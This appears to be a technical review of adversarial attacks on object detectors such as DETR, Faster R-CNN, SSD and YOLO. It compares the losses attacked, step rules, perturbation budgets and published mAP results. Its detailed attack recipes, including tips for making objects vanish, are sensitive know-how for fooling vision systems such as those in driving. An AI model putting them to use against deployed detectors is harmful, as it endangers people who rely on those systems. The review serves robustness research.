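Detection transformers do not use anchors or NMS. The original, DETR, outputs a fixed number of predictions, each with a box and a softmax over the object classes and "no object". Training matches each annotated object to exactly one prediction, and the rest get "no object" as their target. DETR's class loss therefore covers every prediction, much as YOLOv3's objectness loss covers nearly every box. DINO uses a focal loss with separate class scores, as RetinaNet does.

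*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) attacked four versions of DETR through the class loss alone. Its attacks included PGD, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which has no fixed budget. C&W minimizes the size of the change plus a constant c times a misclassification term, so a larger c allows larger changes.

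They also designed an attack that combines losses. It first takes one small step along the gradient of the class loss, then runs C&W with two added terms, one for errors in the box coordinates and one for lost overlap with the annotated box. DETR refines its predictions through a series of decoder layers, and the attack sums the added terms over all these layers.

The table gives the average precision in percent, averaged over the four versions of DETR. This score covers IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so even a slightly displaced box lowers it.

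| Dataset | No attack | PGD, class loss | C&W, class loss, c = 1 | C&W, class loss, c = 5 | Combined losses, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 43.4 | 6.7 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| KITTI | 37.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

Attacking DETR's class loss alone removed about 85 percent of the average precision on COCO and 92 percent on KITTI. Choi and Tian's attack on YOLOv4's class loss removed less than 10 of 80 points on KITTI. The two attacks used different budgets and accuracy scores, but the losses also differ. YOLOv4's class loss applies only to matched boxes, while DETR's also covers whether each prediction is an object.

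False boxes explain only part of the drop. The strongest PGD attack on the smallest DETR also cut average recall on COCO from 57.4 to 16.5 percent, and false boxes away from real objects barely affect recall.

Adding the box losses gave mixed results. The fairest comparison is with C&W at c = 1, which gives the class term nearly the same weight. On COCO, average precision under the combined attack was less than half of what it was under C&W, but on KITTI the two were almost the same. The gain on COCO could also come from the initial step, because Nazeri and colleagues didn't test the parts of their attack separately.

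The combined attack was also more specific to DETR. On Faster R-CNN, the COCO images it made for the smallest DETR caused 43.5 percent of the drop in average precision that they had caused on that DETR. Images from the class-only attacks caused 55 to 67 percent of their original drop.

TOG's four attacks also work on transformers. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) ran them on DETR and Faster R-CNN to test methods that warn of an attack. The paper's best method scored about 94 percent on Faster R-CNN for untargeted, fabrication and mislabeling attacks, where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. For vanishing attacks it scored 70.6 percent, while an older method that compares several versions of the image scored 83.5 percent. Most regions are normally classified as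 background, which may be why a monitor that looks for inconsistent class scores is worse at detecting attacks that turn objects into background.

AFOG, by Yahn and colleagues, attacks the class and box-regression losses together. It also learns a map of weights that concentrates the perturbation on the most sensitive pixels. This map improved AFOG by 15.1 percent on average, so the choice of losses accounts for only part of the attack's strength.

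The vanishing version uses an empty list, so no prediction matches an object and the attack should depend only on the class loss. Yahn and colleagues tested all three versions on COCO with ten steps and a budget of about 8. The table gives the range of mAP in percent for each group of detectors.

| Detectors | No attack | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of DETR | 42.1–43.5 | 4.1–5.2 | 4.5–5.1 | 9.8–11.3 |
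| Seven detectors built on DINO | 49.2–62.1 | 3.8–12.2 | 0.9–4.1 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Deformable DETR, AlignDETR and DETA | 44.5–62.9 | 4.8–25.6 | 1.5–3.7 | 1.4–7.1 |

Across all twelve detectors, the average was 8.7 percent after the untargeted attack, 2.7 after vanishing and 6.1 after fabrication. The vanishing attack was stronger than the untargeted one on every detector except the smaller DETR. Dropping the box-regression loss therefore didn't prevent a stronger attack, although the attack's goal also changed. Yahn and colleagues don't report results for the untargeted attack using each loss alone.

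These results also give no evidence that the focal loss protects a detector from vanishing attacks. DETR and one of the DINO detectors both have a ResNet-50 backbone, but only the DINO detector uses the focal loss. The vanishing attack reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 4.5 percent and the DINO detector's from 49.2 to 1.5 percent. The two detectors differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the focal loss makes a detector more vulnerable either.

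The transformer results also bear on the SSD puzzle. COCO evaluation normally keeps up to 100 boxes per image, including low-scoring ones, so if weak but well-ranked boxes were enough to preserve mAP, the transformers should have kept more of their mAP under the vanishing attack. Their class losses cover all predictions, whereas SSD's covers only a selection. The comparison therefore slightly favours the hypothesis that SSD's selection leaves some boxes out of the attack.

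## Attacks on the two stages of Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN reports a car only if the RPN proposes a region on it and the detection head then classifies that region as a car. An attack on the RPN aims to keep good regions from reaching the head, while an attack on the head changes the class scores of the regions that reach it. Because the two stages share backbone features, an attack on one can also affect the other.

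DAG attacks the head of Faster R-CNN, and RAP attacks its region proposal network (RPN). UEA trains a separate network to produce the perturbation.

### DAG: a wrong label for every region

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which treats each proposed region as a separate classification problem and tries to make the head misclassify them all.

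DAG first collects the regions from the original image. To get more of them, it raises the IoU limit of the RPN's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average from around 300 regions per image to around 3,000. Two boxes 100 pixels wide that differ only by a sideways shift have an IoU of 0.70 when they are 18 pixels apart and 0.90 when they are 5 pixels apart, so the higher limit keeps regions that are only a few pixels apart. DAG then selects the regions that have an IoU above 0.1 with an annotated object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class, and does not attack background regions.

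DAG then gives each region a wrong label. For every image, it shuffles the list of 21 Pascal VOC classes, including background, so that no class keeps its own label. For example, all cars in an image might get the label "bus". A class has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting the background label, in which case the attack tries to make the detector miss those objects.

The loss is

L = Σ (z_true − z_wrong)

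where z_true and z_wrong are a region's logits for its correct and assigned labels. The sum covers only regions that the head still classifies correctly. With g as the gradient of L, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5 · g / max|g|

In each step, the pixel value with the largest gradient changes by 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the others change in proportion. DAG has no fixed limit on the total perturbation. It stops when the head misclassifies every collected region, or after 150 steps.

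In one example, a region has probabilities of 0.931 for "car", 0.060 for background and 0.005 for "bus", and "bus" is the assigned label. DAG pushes the "car" logit down and the "bus" logit up with equal weight. If the other logits stay the same, the two logits are equal after each has moved by 2.6. "Car" and "bus" then have a probability of about 0.34 each, and background has 0.30. One more small step puts "bus" ahead, and DAG drops the region from the sum. If "bus" had started at 0.001, background would have overtaken "car" first, and DAG would have dropped the region before "bus" became the most likely class.

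This rule saves effort, but it can leave a region barely misclassified. The detector in the example would report nothing for this region at a confidence threshold of 0.7, but both a bus and a car at 0.3. Later steps may push the scores further apart, because they change pixels that this region shares with other regions.

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 images of the Pascal VOC 2007 test set. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each finished perturbation, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. The table gives mAP in percent for two backbones, ZFNet and VGG16, each trained on one or two years of Pascal VOC.

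| Backbone | Training data | No attack | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet | 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG16 | 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG16 | 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The shuffled perturbations did almost no damage, so an attack's effect depends on the pattern of the changes and not just their size. More training data made the detectors more accurate but lowered their mAP under attack.

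DAG took 47 steps on average for the ZFNet detector trained on 2007 data and 41 for the VGG16 detector trained on the same data. Fewer than 1 percent of images still had correctly classified regions at the step limit. Some later papers, however, give 150 to 200 steps as typical for DAG.

### RAP: moving the regions

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the RPN instead. Their attack, RAP, minimizes the sum of two losses:

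L_label = Σ log s

L_shape = Σ [ (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)² ]

Here, s is a region's objectness score, and the four Δ terms are the offsets that the RPN predicts to turn an anchor into a region. Both sums cover regions with an objectness score above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with an annotated object. The first loss lowers their objectness scores, and the second pulls every offset towards τ, a false target that Li and colleagues set to 100,000.

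Such a large τ gives the box loss a far larger gradient than the objectness loss. The derivative of log s with respect to the objectness logit is 1 − s, which never exceeds 1. The derivative of (Δx − τ)² with respect to Δx is 2(Δx − τ), or about −200,000 for any realistic offset. Unless the pixels affect objectness vastly more than they affect the offsets, the box term almost entirely determines the direction of each step, so RAP with these settings is in effect a box-regression attack.

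The box term pushes all four offsets up, which moves a region right and down and enlarges it. Suppose a region of 128 by 128 pixels fits a car exactly. If the attack raises Δx and Δy by 0.5 and doubles the width and height, the new region has the same top left corner but measures 256 by 256 pixels. The car fills a quarter of it, so the IoU is 0.25. The head then has to recognize the car from a region that contains mostly road.

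RAP is designed to stop when no region meets the selection rule, after 210 steps, or when the image quality falls below 30 decibels, a typical change of about 8 per colour value. Li and colleagues report that every run ended at the step limit, so regions near the objects must have kept an objectness above 0.4. This suggests that RAP displaced regions more than it suppressed them.

They used 3,000 images from COCO and measured mAP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The table gives the results in percent for attacks on each detector's own RPN.

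| Backbone | No attack, 0.5 | RAP, 0.5 | No attack, 0.7 | RAP, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 54.5 | 10.6 |

Random noise lowered mAP by less than 1 point. The deeper ResNets kept more of their accuracy than VGG16, so a result for Faster R-CNN with one backbone may not apply to another.

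### UEA: a trained generator

DAG and RAP optimize a new perturbation for each image. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduces UEA, which instead trains a generator network to turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The generator is trained on DAG's class loss and on a feature loss that pulls two of the backbone's feature maps towards fixed random values. The feature loss gives more weight to places where the RPN proposes objects. Two further loss terms keep the output close to the original image.

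UEA and DAG both reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 70 to 5 percent. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image and DAG took 9.3. Without the feature loss, UEA's generator was about as effective against Faster R-CNN but much less effective against SSD300, which uses the same type of backbone. The feature loss therefore mainly helped the attack transfer to SSD300, on which Wei and colleagues had not trained the generator. With both losses, UEA lowered SSD300's mAP from 68 to 20 percent, while DAG's images lowered it only to 64.

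DAG and UEA also caused different errors. On five example images, DAG made Faster R-CNN miss all objects in two and mislabel them in the other three. UEA made it detect nothing in all five. Wei and colleagues attribute this to damaged features that leave the RPN unable to propose usable regions.

### Four attacks on the same detector

Chow and colleagues ran these three attacks and untargeted TOG on one Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone. Without an attack, the detector had an mAP of 67.37 percent on Pascal VOC and took 0.14 seconds per image. The times below include detection, and the largest pixel change is measured on a 0 to 255 scale.

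| Attack | Losses attacked | Remaining mAP (%) | Steps | Time per image (s) | Largest pixel change | Pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | Whole training loss | 2.64 | 10 | 1.68 | 8 | 98 |
| DAG | Head class scores | 3.56 | More than 30 | 7.99 | 6 | 49 |
| RAP | RPN objectness and box | 4.78 | More than 30 | 4.04 | 21 | 53 |
| UEA | Head class scores and backbone features | 18.07 | One pass | 0.17 | 87 | 96 |

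Attacking either the head or the RPN alone removed over 90 percent of the detector's mAP. The ranking doesn't show which loss is best to attack, because the attacks also differ in many other ways.

TOG's lead over DAG is less than 1 point, but TOG's perturbation was about 29 times as large by a measure that averages over the whole image. TOG changes nearly every pixel by close to the maximum allowed, while DAG makes most of its changes at a few sensitive pixels. TOG might do worse than DAG if both had to stay within the same average change.

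The gap between TOG and DAG is also about as large as the variation in DAG's result. In a separate test of how well the attacks survive resizing, Chow and colleagues report 2.84 percent for DAG on the same detector at the same image size, instead of 3.56, which puts DAG only 0.2 points behind TOG. The choice of TOG variant matters more, since the vanishing version left 0.14 percent on this detector.

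UEA came last largely because of image size. Its generator produces images of 300 by 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues enlarged to 600 by 600 for this comparison. When the detector received the images at their original size, UEA reduced mAP from 65.33 percent to 3.86 percent.

The implementations may also differ. Chow and colleagues' formula for DAG uses confidence scores and regions from the current image, whereas Xie and colleagues use logits and regions from the original image.

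### A closer test of the RPN's losses

*TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on the RPN's objectness loss, its box-regression loss, and both together under matched settings, using 1,000 COCO images, ε = 15 and at most 20 steps. A fourth version attacked only intermediate feature maps, making them as different as possible from the original image's. The table gives mAP (%) for attacks that used the detector's own RPN.

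| Backbone | No attack | Objectness | Box regression | Both | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 47 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 58 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 62 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ResNet-152 | 63 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Attacking box regression was at least as effective as attacking objectness on all four detectors. The scores are too close to zero to rank the losses with much confidence, but they show that an attack can disable Faster R-CNN without using any objectness or class score in its loss.

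Combining the two losses brought no clear benefit, probably because the gradient of the box loss shrinks too quickly. This version of the box loss is exp(−S), where S is the total squared error of the offsets, and its gradient contains the same factor. The factor is 0.61 at S = 0.5 but only 0.00005 at S = 10. The box loss still works on its own because the attack rescales the gradient and uses its sign. When it is added to the objectness loss, however, its gradient soon becomes too small to affect the sum. The "both" attack is then almost the same as the objectness attack, which is consistent with the table. In RAP, the box term instead outweighs the objectness term.

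These results also don't prove that objects failed to reach the head. The RPN's gradient passes through the shared backbone, so the perturbation may damage the features that the head needs to recognize a car even in a well-placed region. The success of the feature attack makes this plausible. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the head the regions from the original image and the features from the attacked one. A recovery in mAP would suggest that lost or misplaced regions were the main cause.

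### Regions that change during the attack

When an attack on the head changes the pixels, it can also change which regions the RPN proposes. Xie and colleagues found that after an attack on the original 300 or so regions, the RPN may propose different ones that the head still classifies correctly. DAG therefore loosens NMS to include more regions. With regions every few pixels, any new region probably lies close to one already attacked. In their tests, mAP under attack fell as they raised the NMS limit.

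An alternative is to rerun the RPN at every step and attack the regions it currently proposes. This keeps the attack up to date, but the loss can jump between steps when regions enter or leave the list. The gradient doesn't account for these jumps because it reflects only how the loss changes for the current regions.

### Random samples in the training code

An attacker who reuses the losses from ordinary training code also reuses its random sampling. In Debian's copy of torchvision, a standard library that includes Faster R-CNN, the RPN code in *rpn.py* computes the objectness loss on only a random sample of anchors, as in the original paper. Facebook's detection library, Detectron2, follows a similar rule. *Source code for detectron2.modeling.sampling* draws object samples up to a set share and fills the remaining places with background samples.

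This sampling is a bigger problem for vanishing attacks than for untargeted ones. While the car is in the annotations, its anchors count as objects, and object anchors can fill up to half of the sample. If the attacker deletes the car from the annotations, its anchors count as background, along with thousands of others. Suppose 50 of 20,000 anchors lie on the car and the sample contains 256. The sample then includes an average of 0.64 anchors from the car, and in about half of all steps it includes none. In those steps, the loss has no term that directly lowers the car's objectness.

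The attacker can avoid this by computing the loss over all anchors. Ren and colleagues did not do this in training because background anchors would dominate, but their dominance matters less in a vanishing attack because, with an objectness target of 0, an anchor's weight in the gradient equals its objectness. If the car's 50 anchors have an objectness of 0.95 and the other 19,950 have 0.001, the car's anchors have a total weight of 47.5 and the others about 20.

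The head has its own sampling rules. During training, Debian's copy of torchvision's head code adds the annotated boxes to the RPN's regions and samples from the combined list. MMDetection, a third library, also adds annotated boxes by default, according to OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.core.bbox.samplers.random_sampler*. A mislabeling attack that uses this code can therefore include a perfectly placed region on the car, even if the RPN no longer proposes one. The attack may devote part of its budget to a region that the detector won't use when it runs normally.

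When the list of annotations is empty, Torchvision labels every region as background, so the head's class loss still works. Under the original rules for the head, no region would qualify as background. But Torchvision computes its losses only in training mode, which can keep a different number of regions than test mode does. In test mode it returns only the final boxes and discards the background scores, so an attacker who starts from that output can lower object scores but can't directly raise the background score.

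### Where the gradient stops

Changing the pixels can move a region or change whether the RPN selects it, but standard code omits both effects from the gradient of the head's loss. Torchvision and the code released by Ren and colleagues both stop the gradient at the predicted box offsets. Torchvision also stops it at the objectness scores before using them to rank regions.

Ren and colleagues describe an exact method that includes the gradient through box positions, but it needs a different layer for extracting features from each region, and they left it out of scope. They found that joint training without this gradient gave results close to those of training the two stages in turn, but that doesn't show whether the missing gradient matters for an attack. Even the exact method would not solve the ranking problem. A small change in objectness usually leaves the selected regions the same and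 occasionally swaps one for another, so the selection doesn't change smoothly and provides no useful gradient.

An attacker can still influence the proposals' position and rank by adding the RPN's losses. The gradients of these losses reach the pixels through the RPN's outputs, without passing through the head.

### Why a vanishing attack uses both stages

This gap in the gradient is one reason to combine the RPN's objectness loss with the head's class loss, as *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* does in its vanishing attack. Another is that each loss covers regions the other misses.

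Suppose the head receives the 300 best-ranked regions and 40 of them lie on the car. An attack on objectness alone has to push all 40 out of the top 300. If it pushes out only 39 and the head gives the remaining one a "car" probability of 0.931, the detector still reports the car. Torchvision's default minimum objectness is 0, so regions on the car may stay in the top 300 despite very low scores if the image has few other plausible regions.

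An attack on the head alone would have to make the head reject all 40 regions. It would have no effect on a region on the car at rank 310, because that region is not passed to the head. After the next step, the region may rise to rank 290 and produce a correct detection. The objectness loss covers the region's anchor at any rank if the attacker computes the loss over all anchors, so it helps keep the region from reaching the head. If the region reaches the head anyway, the head's class loss starts to push it towards background.

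The two losses are also easier to combine than RAP's. Both are cross-entropy losses, whose derivative with respect to a single logit never exceeds 1, so neither inherently outweighs the other by several orders of magnitude. Their balance still depends on how many anchors and regions each loss averages over.

In the RAP paper, Li and colleagues similarly suggested combining RAP with DAG because the two attack different stages. Attacking a single stage is enough to ruin mAP, as the near-zero scores show, but making one particular car disappear is a stricter goal. To measure the benefit of attacking both stages, an experiment would have to run the same vanishing attack with each loss alone and with both, and count the objects that remain.

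## Attacks on the box-regression loss and on several losses at once

An attack on the box-regression loss moves and resizes boxes. The loss doesn't depend on the class scores, so an object can keep its label while its box moves off it. If the attack targets the first stage of Faster R-CNN, the second stage can still correct a misplaced box, whereas in a one-stage detector that box is the final output.

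### How far a box has to move

Suppose SSD places a box of 100 by 60 pixels exactly on a car, and an attack shifts it 19 pixels to the right and 12 down. The box and the car now share 3,888 square pixels and together cover 8,112, so the IoU is 0.48. At the usual mAP threshold of 0.5, the car counts as missed and the box as a false positive, even if the label and confidence haven't changed. At a threshold of 0.7, a shift of 10 pixels to the right and 6 down has the same effect.

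Smaller errors do not lower the detector's score. A box of 75 by 45 pixels inside the car's outline has an IoU of 0.56 and counts as correct, but a system that estimates distance from a box's height would place the car a third farther away. *ShrinkBox* (2025) demonstrates this with a backdoor that makes YOLOv9 draw boxes too small. The detector's mAP did not fall, but the average error of a distance estimator that used its boxes rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres.

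With SSD's smooth L1 loss, the gradient for a coordinate equals its error until the error reaches 1, and stays constant in size after that. A perfectly predicted coordinate has no gradient at first, so the attack starts with coordinates that are slightly wrong and pushes each one further in the direction of its error. Several anchors usually match the same car, and their errors can point in different directions. Their boxes may drift too far apart for NMS to remove the extras, which would leave the car with several misplaced boxes.

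### Near-zero scores from the box loss alone

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, attacked SSD's two losses separately on Pascal VOC with ε = 8. The class-loss attack cut mAP from 72.1 to 1.5 percent, and the box-loss attack cut it to 0.0. Even with ε = 2, mAP fell to about 4 percent.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran the same two attacks on more detectors, using 20 steps of size ε/4. They also tested an attack on both losses together that weights each object according to how common its class is in the image. DN-DETR is a detection transformer. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

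| Detector | Dataset | ε | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Pascal VOC | 8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 8 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | COCO | 4 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | COCO | 4 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

The box-loss attack disabled every detector in the table. On SSD it was slightly weaker than the class-loss attack, whereas Zhang and Wang found it slightly stronger. Both results are weak evidence about which loss is the better target, because the scores are so low.

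### Each attack also harms the other output

Zhang and Wang give two reasons why an attack on one loss can ruin the whole detector. The class and box outputs share backbone features, so a perturbation that damages those features affects both. NMS also connects the two outputs because it uses both.

They tested this on SSD with a single step of size 8. For candidates whose anchors had an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated object, they measured how often the predicted class was right and how well the predicted box overlapped the annotated one. Each attack lowered both measures. They measured before NMS, so NMS can't be the cause, and the shared backbone is the likely explanation.

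A single step is much weaker than the attacks that brought mAP close to zero. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the box-loss attack's final damage came from misplaced boxes and how much from wrong class scores.

Zhang and Wang also plotted the class gradient against the box gradient for each pixel value of an image. The gradients covered different ranges of values, and their directions were often inconsistent. In a t-SNE plot of many adversarial versions of one image, the class-loss and box-loss versions partly overlapped, whereas in Choi and Tian's similar plot for YOLOv4 they did not. If these plots are representative, a box-loss attack should damage the class scores more on SSD than on YOLOv4.

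### Why YOLOv4 lost so little

Choi and Tian's box-loss attack cost YOLOv4 only about 11 points of mAP on KITTI, with the same ε of 8. The two experiments differed in at least six ways:

| | SSD, Zhang and Wang | YOLOv4, Choi and Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a box | Class probability | Objectness × class probability |
| Boxes with a box loss | Often several per object | Probably fewer per object |
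| Box loss | Smooth L1 on four offsets | IoU, centre distance and proportions |
| Attack steps | Up to 20 | 10 |
| Dataset | Pascal VOC, 20 classes | KITTI, 3 classes |
| Training | From scratch, with SSD's loss | YOLOv4's own loss |

The number of steps is an unlikely explanation. Going from one step to ten hardly increased the damage to YOLOv4, while SSD's mAP collapsed within a few steps.

The dataset alone doesn't explain the difference either. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran a 40-step box-loss attack on a standard SSD trained on KITTI, and mAP fell from 79.8 to 27.5 percent. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For their 1024 by 1024 images, that is a typical change of 0.14 on the 0 to 255 scale. With a limit of 3 (a typical change of 0.43), mAP fell to 7.0 percent. These perturbations are much smaller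 overall than ε = 8 allows, yet they did far more damage than Choi and Tian's attack.

SSD's weakness does not depend on one training recipe either. Zhang and Wang trained their SSD from scratch and kept its batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's features. Lébé and colleagues removed those layers, and Li, Chen and Hu started from a pretrained backbone. All three SSDs fell below 6 percent on Pascal VOC under a box-loss attack. Something in YOLOv4's training could still have made it more resistant.

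The box-loss formula is also a weak explanation, because the loss responds even to small shifts. Moving a perfectly placed 100-pixel-wide box sideways by one pixel raises YOLOv4's IoU term by about 0.02. The IoU term stops changing once the boxes no longer overlap, but by then the attack has succeeded.

The objectness score is a more plausible reason. A box-loss attack disturbs backbone features across the image, which in SSD can turn a car into background or empty road into a false object. In YOLOv4, a high class score on empty road produces no detection if the objectness stays near zero, so damage to the class scores would matter mainly on real objects.

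Another plausible reason is that the loss covers too few boxes. If an attack displaces a car's matched box but not a neighbouring one, YOLOv4 may output both. The neighbouring box still counts as a correct detection, although the displaced box may rank above it and lower precision.

Running the box-loss attack twice on the same YOLOv4 could test this last explanation without training a new detector. The first run would use the usual matched boxes, and the second would use every candidate that overlaps an annotated object. If only the second run made mAP collapse, the number of boxes the attack covers would be the main cause.

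A second test would combine the attacked box positions with the original scores, and the original positions with the attacked scores. Running it on both SSD and YOLOv4 would show whether the damage comes from shifted boxes or changed scores. To test the effect of the objectness score, researchers would have to train two detectors with the same backbone, data and box loss, one with objectness and one with a background class.

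### Patches outside the objects

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, separated the effects of class scores, box positions and false objects. They changed only small patches of background near the objects. This can work because the network uses the surroundings of an object to recognize and locate it. The attack on each image minimizes up to three terms:

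L_class = −Σ log s_wrong over boxes on objects

L_shape = exp(−S)

L_false = −Σ log s_object over background boxes near a patch

Here s_wrong is the highest score among the incorrect classes, including background. S is the sum of the squared errors in the offsets of all boxes on objects, so minimizing L_shape increases those errors. The first two terms cover every box that has a score above 0.1 and an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated object. In the third term, s_object is the highest score of any object class, so minimizing L_false creates false objects.

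They tested five versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones and eight one-stage detectors on 2,000 COCO images. The one-stage detectors were YOLOv2, YOLOv3, and two versions each of SSD and its derivatives RFB and FSSD. For Faster R-CNN, the attack used only the RPN's outputs. The table gives mAP in percent, averaged over each group.

| Detectors | IoU threshold | No attack | Class | Shape | Class and shape | False objects | All three |
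|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.5 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 41.1 | 49.8 | 36.3 |
| Two-stage | 0.7 | 50.1 | 32.8 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 41.1 | 29.7 |
| One-stage | 0.5 | 49.1 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 27.8 |
| One-stage | 0.7 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 26.1 | 20.0 |

Random noise in the patches hardly changed mAP.

Li, Bian and colleagues conclude that the shape term works less well on two-stage detectors because the second stage corrects the boxes again. Their results at an IoU threshold of 0.5 support this, since the shape term was weaker than the class term on four of the five two-stage detectors but stronger on seven of the eight one-stage detectors. At 0.7, however, the shape term was stronger on all five two-stage detectors. The second stage may therefore move a displaced box close enough to the object to pass the lower threshold but not the higher one.

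The results from Li, Bian and colleagues don't show that two-stage detectors resist shape attacks better overall. The shape term removed about 30 percent of the original mAP for both one-stage and two-stage detectors at a threshold of 0.5, and about 40 percent at 0.7. The team also allowed larger perturbations for one-stage detectors, limiting the typical change inside a patch to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 4.5 for two-stage ones.

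The difference is clearer for the false-object term, which removed 38 percent of the one-stage detectors' mAP at a threshold of 0.5 but only 20 percent of the two-stage detectors'. In Faster R-CNN, this term creates false proposals, which the second stage can still reject as background.

They also tried to create false objects of one chosen class, "person". This lowered the one-stage detectors' mAP by only about 8 percent, and they conclude that targeting one class is harder than creating false objects of any class. But mAP on COCO is an average over 80 classes, and false "person" boxes directly lower the average precision of only one. The small drop may therefore be a poor measure of how many false people the detectors reported.

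At a threshold of 0.5, the shape term lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 46.6 to 26.9 percent and YOLOv3's from 49.0 to 33.9 percent, even though the attack changed only background patches. The class term lowered both scores less. An objectness score evidently doesn't protect a detector from every attack on box positions. The shape term covers all confident boxes on an object, so these results slightly favour one explanation of the YOLOv4 puzzle, that Choi and Tian's loss covered too few boxes.

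Combining the class and shape terms gave nearly the same result as the class term alone. Li, Bian and colleagues suggest that the combined attack reaches the distortion limit too soon. The shape term may also add too little to the sum, because its gradient shrinks as the box errors grow, as in *TransRPN*'s combined attack.

Adding the false-object term strengthened the attack more, and all three terms together gave the lowest average mAP. On YOLOv3, however, the false-object term alone gave a lower mAP than all three together, 32.7 percent compared with 33.3.

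### When adding losses helps

Suppose an image has four pixel values, and an attacker wants to raise both the class loss and the box loss. The table gives the gradient of each loss and the direction in which a signed step moves each pixel.

| Pixel | Class gradient | Box gradient | Class attack | Box attack | Attack on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.2 | Up | Up | Up |
| B | +0.4 | −0.1 | Up | Down | Up |
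| C | −0.1 | +0.3 | Down | Up | Up |
| D | −0.2 | +0.1 | Down | Up | Down |

With a step size of 1, and if the gradients stay constant during the step, the losses change as follows:

| Attack | Change in class loss | Change in box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Box loss | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Sum | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Attacking the sum raises both losses, but each by less than an attack on that loss alone. Each single-loss attack lowers the other loss. If the two gradients had the same sign at every pixel, the total increase from attacking the sum would be 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9. Each pixel where they have opposite signs reduces this total by twice the smaller gradient's magnitude. The reduction is 0.2 at each of pixels B, C and D, which leaves 1.3.

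Whether the higher total helps depends on the attacker's goal. If the car's label changes once the class loss has risen by 1.1, the class attack succeeds in this step, but the attack on the sum does not. Attacking the sum is more useful if some objects are easier to mislabel and others have boxes that are easier to shift, or if the attacker wants both errors at once.

The relative scale of the losses also affects the attack. If the box loss were ten times as large, the attack on the sum would move all four pixels in the same directions as the box attack, and the class loss would fall. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) reports that RAP's box term can stall an attack in this way, and replaces it with a loss designed to make the detected boxes drift.

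Detectors trained on adversarial images provide better evidence about combined losses, because they still partly work under attack. Li, Chen and Hu tested three such detectors on COCO with ε = 4. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
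| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

The class loss was clearly the better target on all three detectors. Attacking both losses was 3.8 points less effective than attacking the class loss alone on Faster R-CNN, 1.2 points more effective on FCOS and about the same on DN-DETR. The comparison isn't exact, because the combined attack also weights the classes unequally. The ranking may also be specific to these detectors, since their training could have protected them more against one attack than the other.

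Other papers disagree about how to handle the conflict. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that attacking the total loss produced poor training images, because the class and box effects can "mutually cancel out". The paper instead makes one image from each loss and keeps one of the two, following Zhang and Wang. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) objects that an image made from a single loss may not harm both the class and box predictions.

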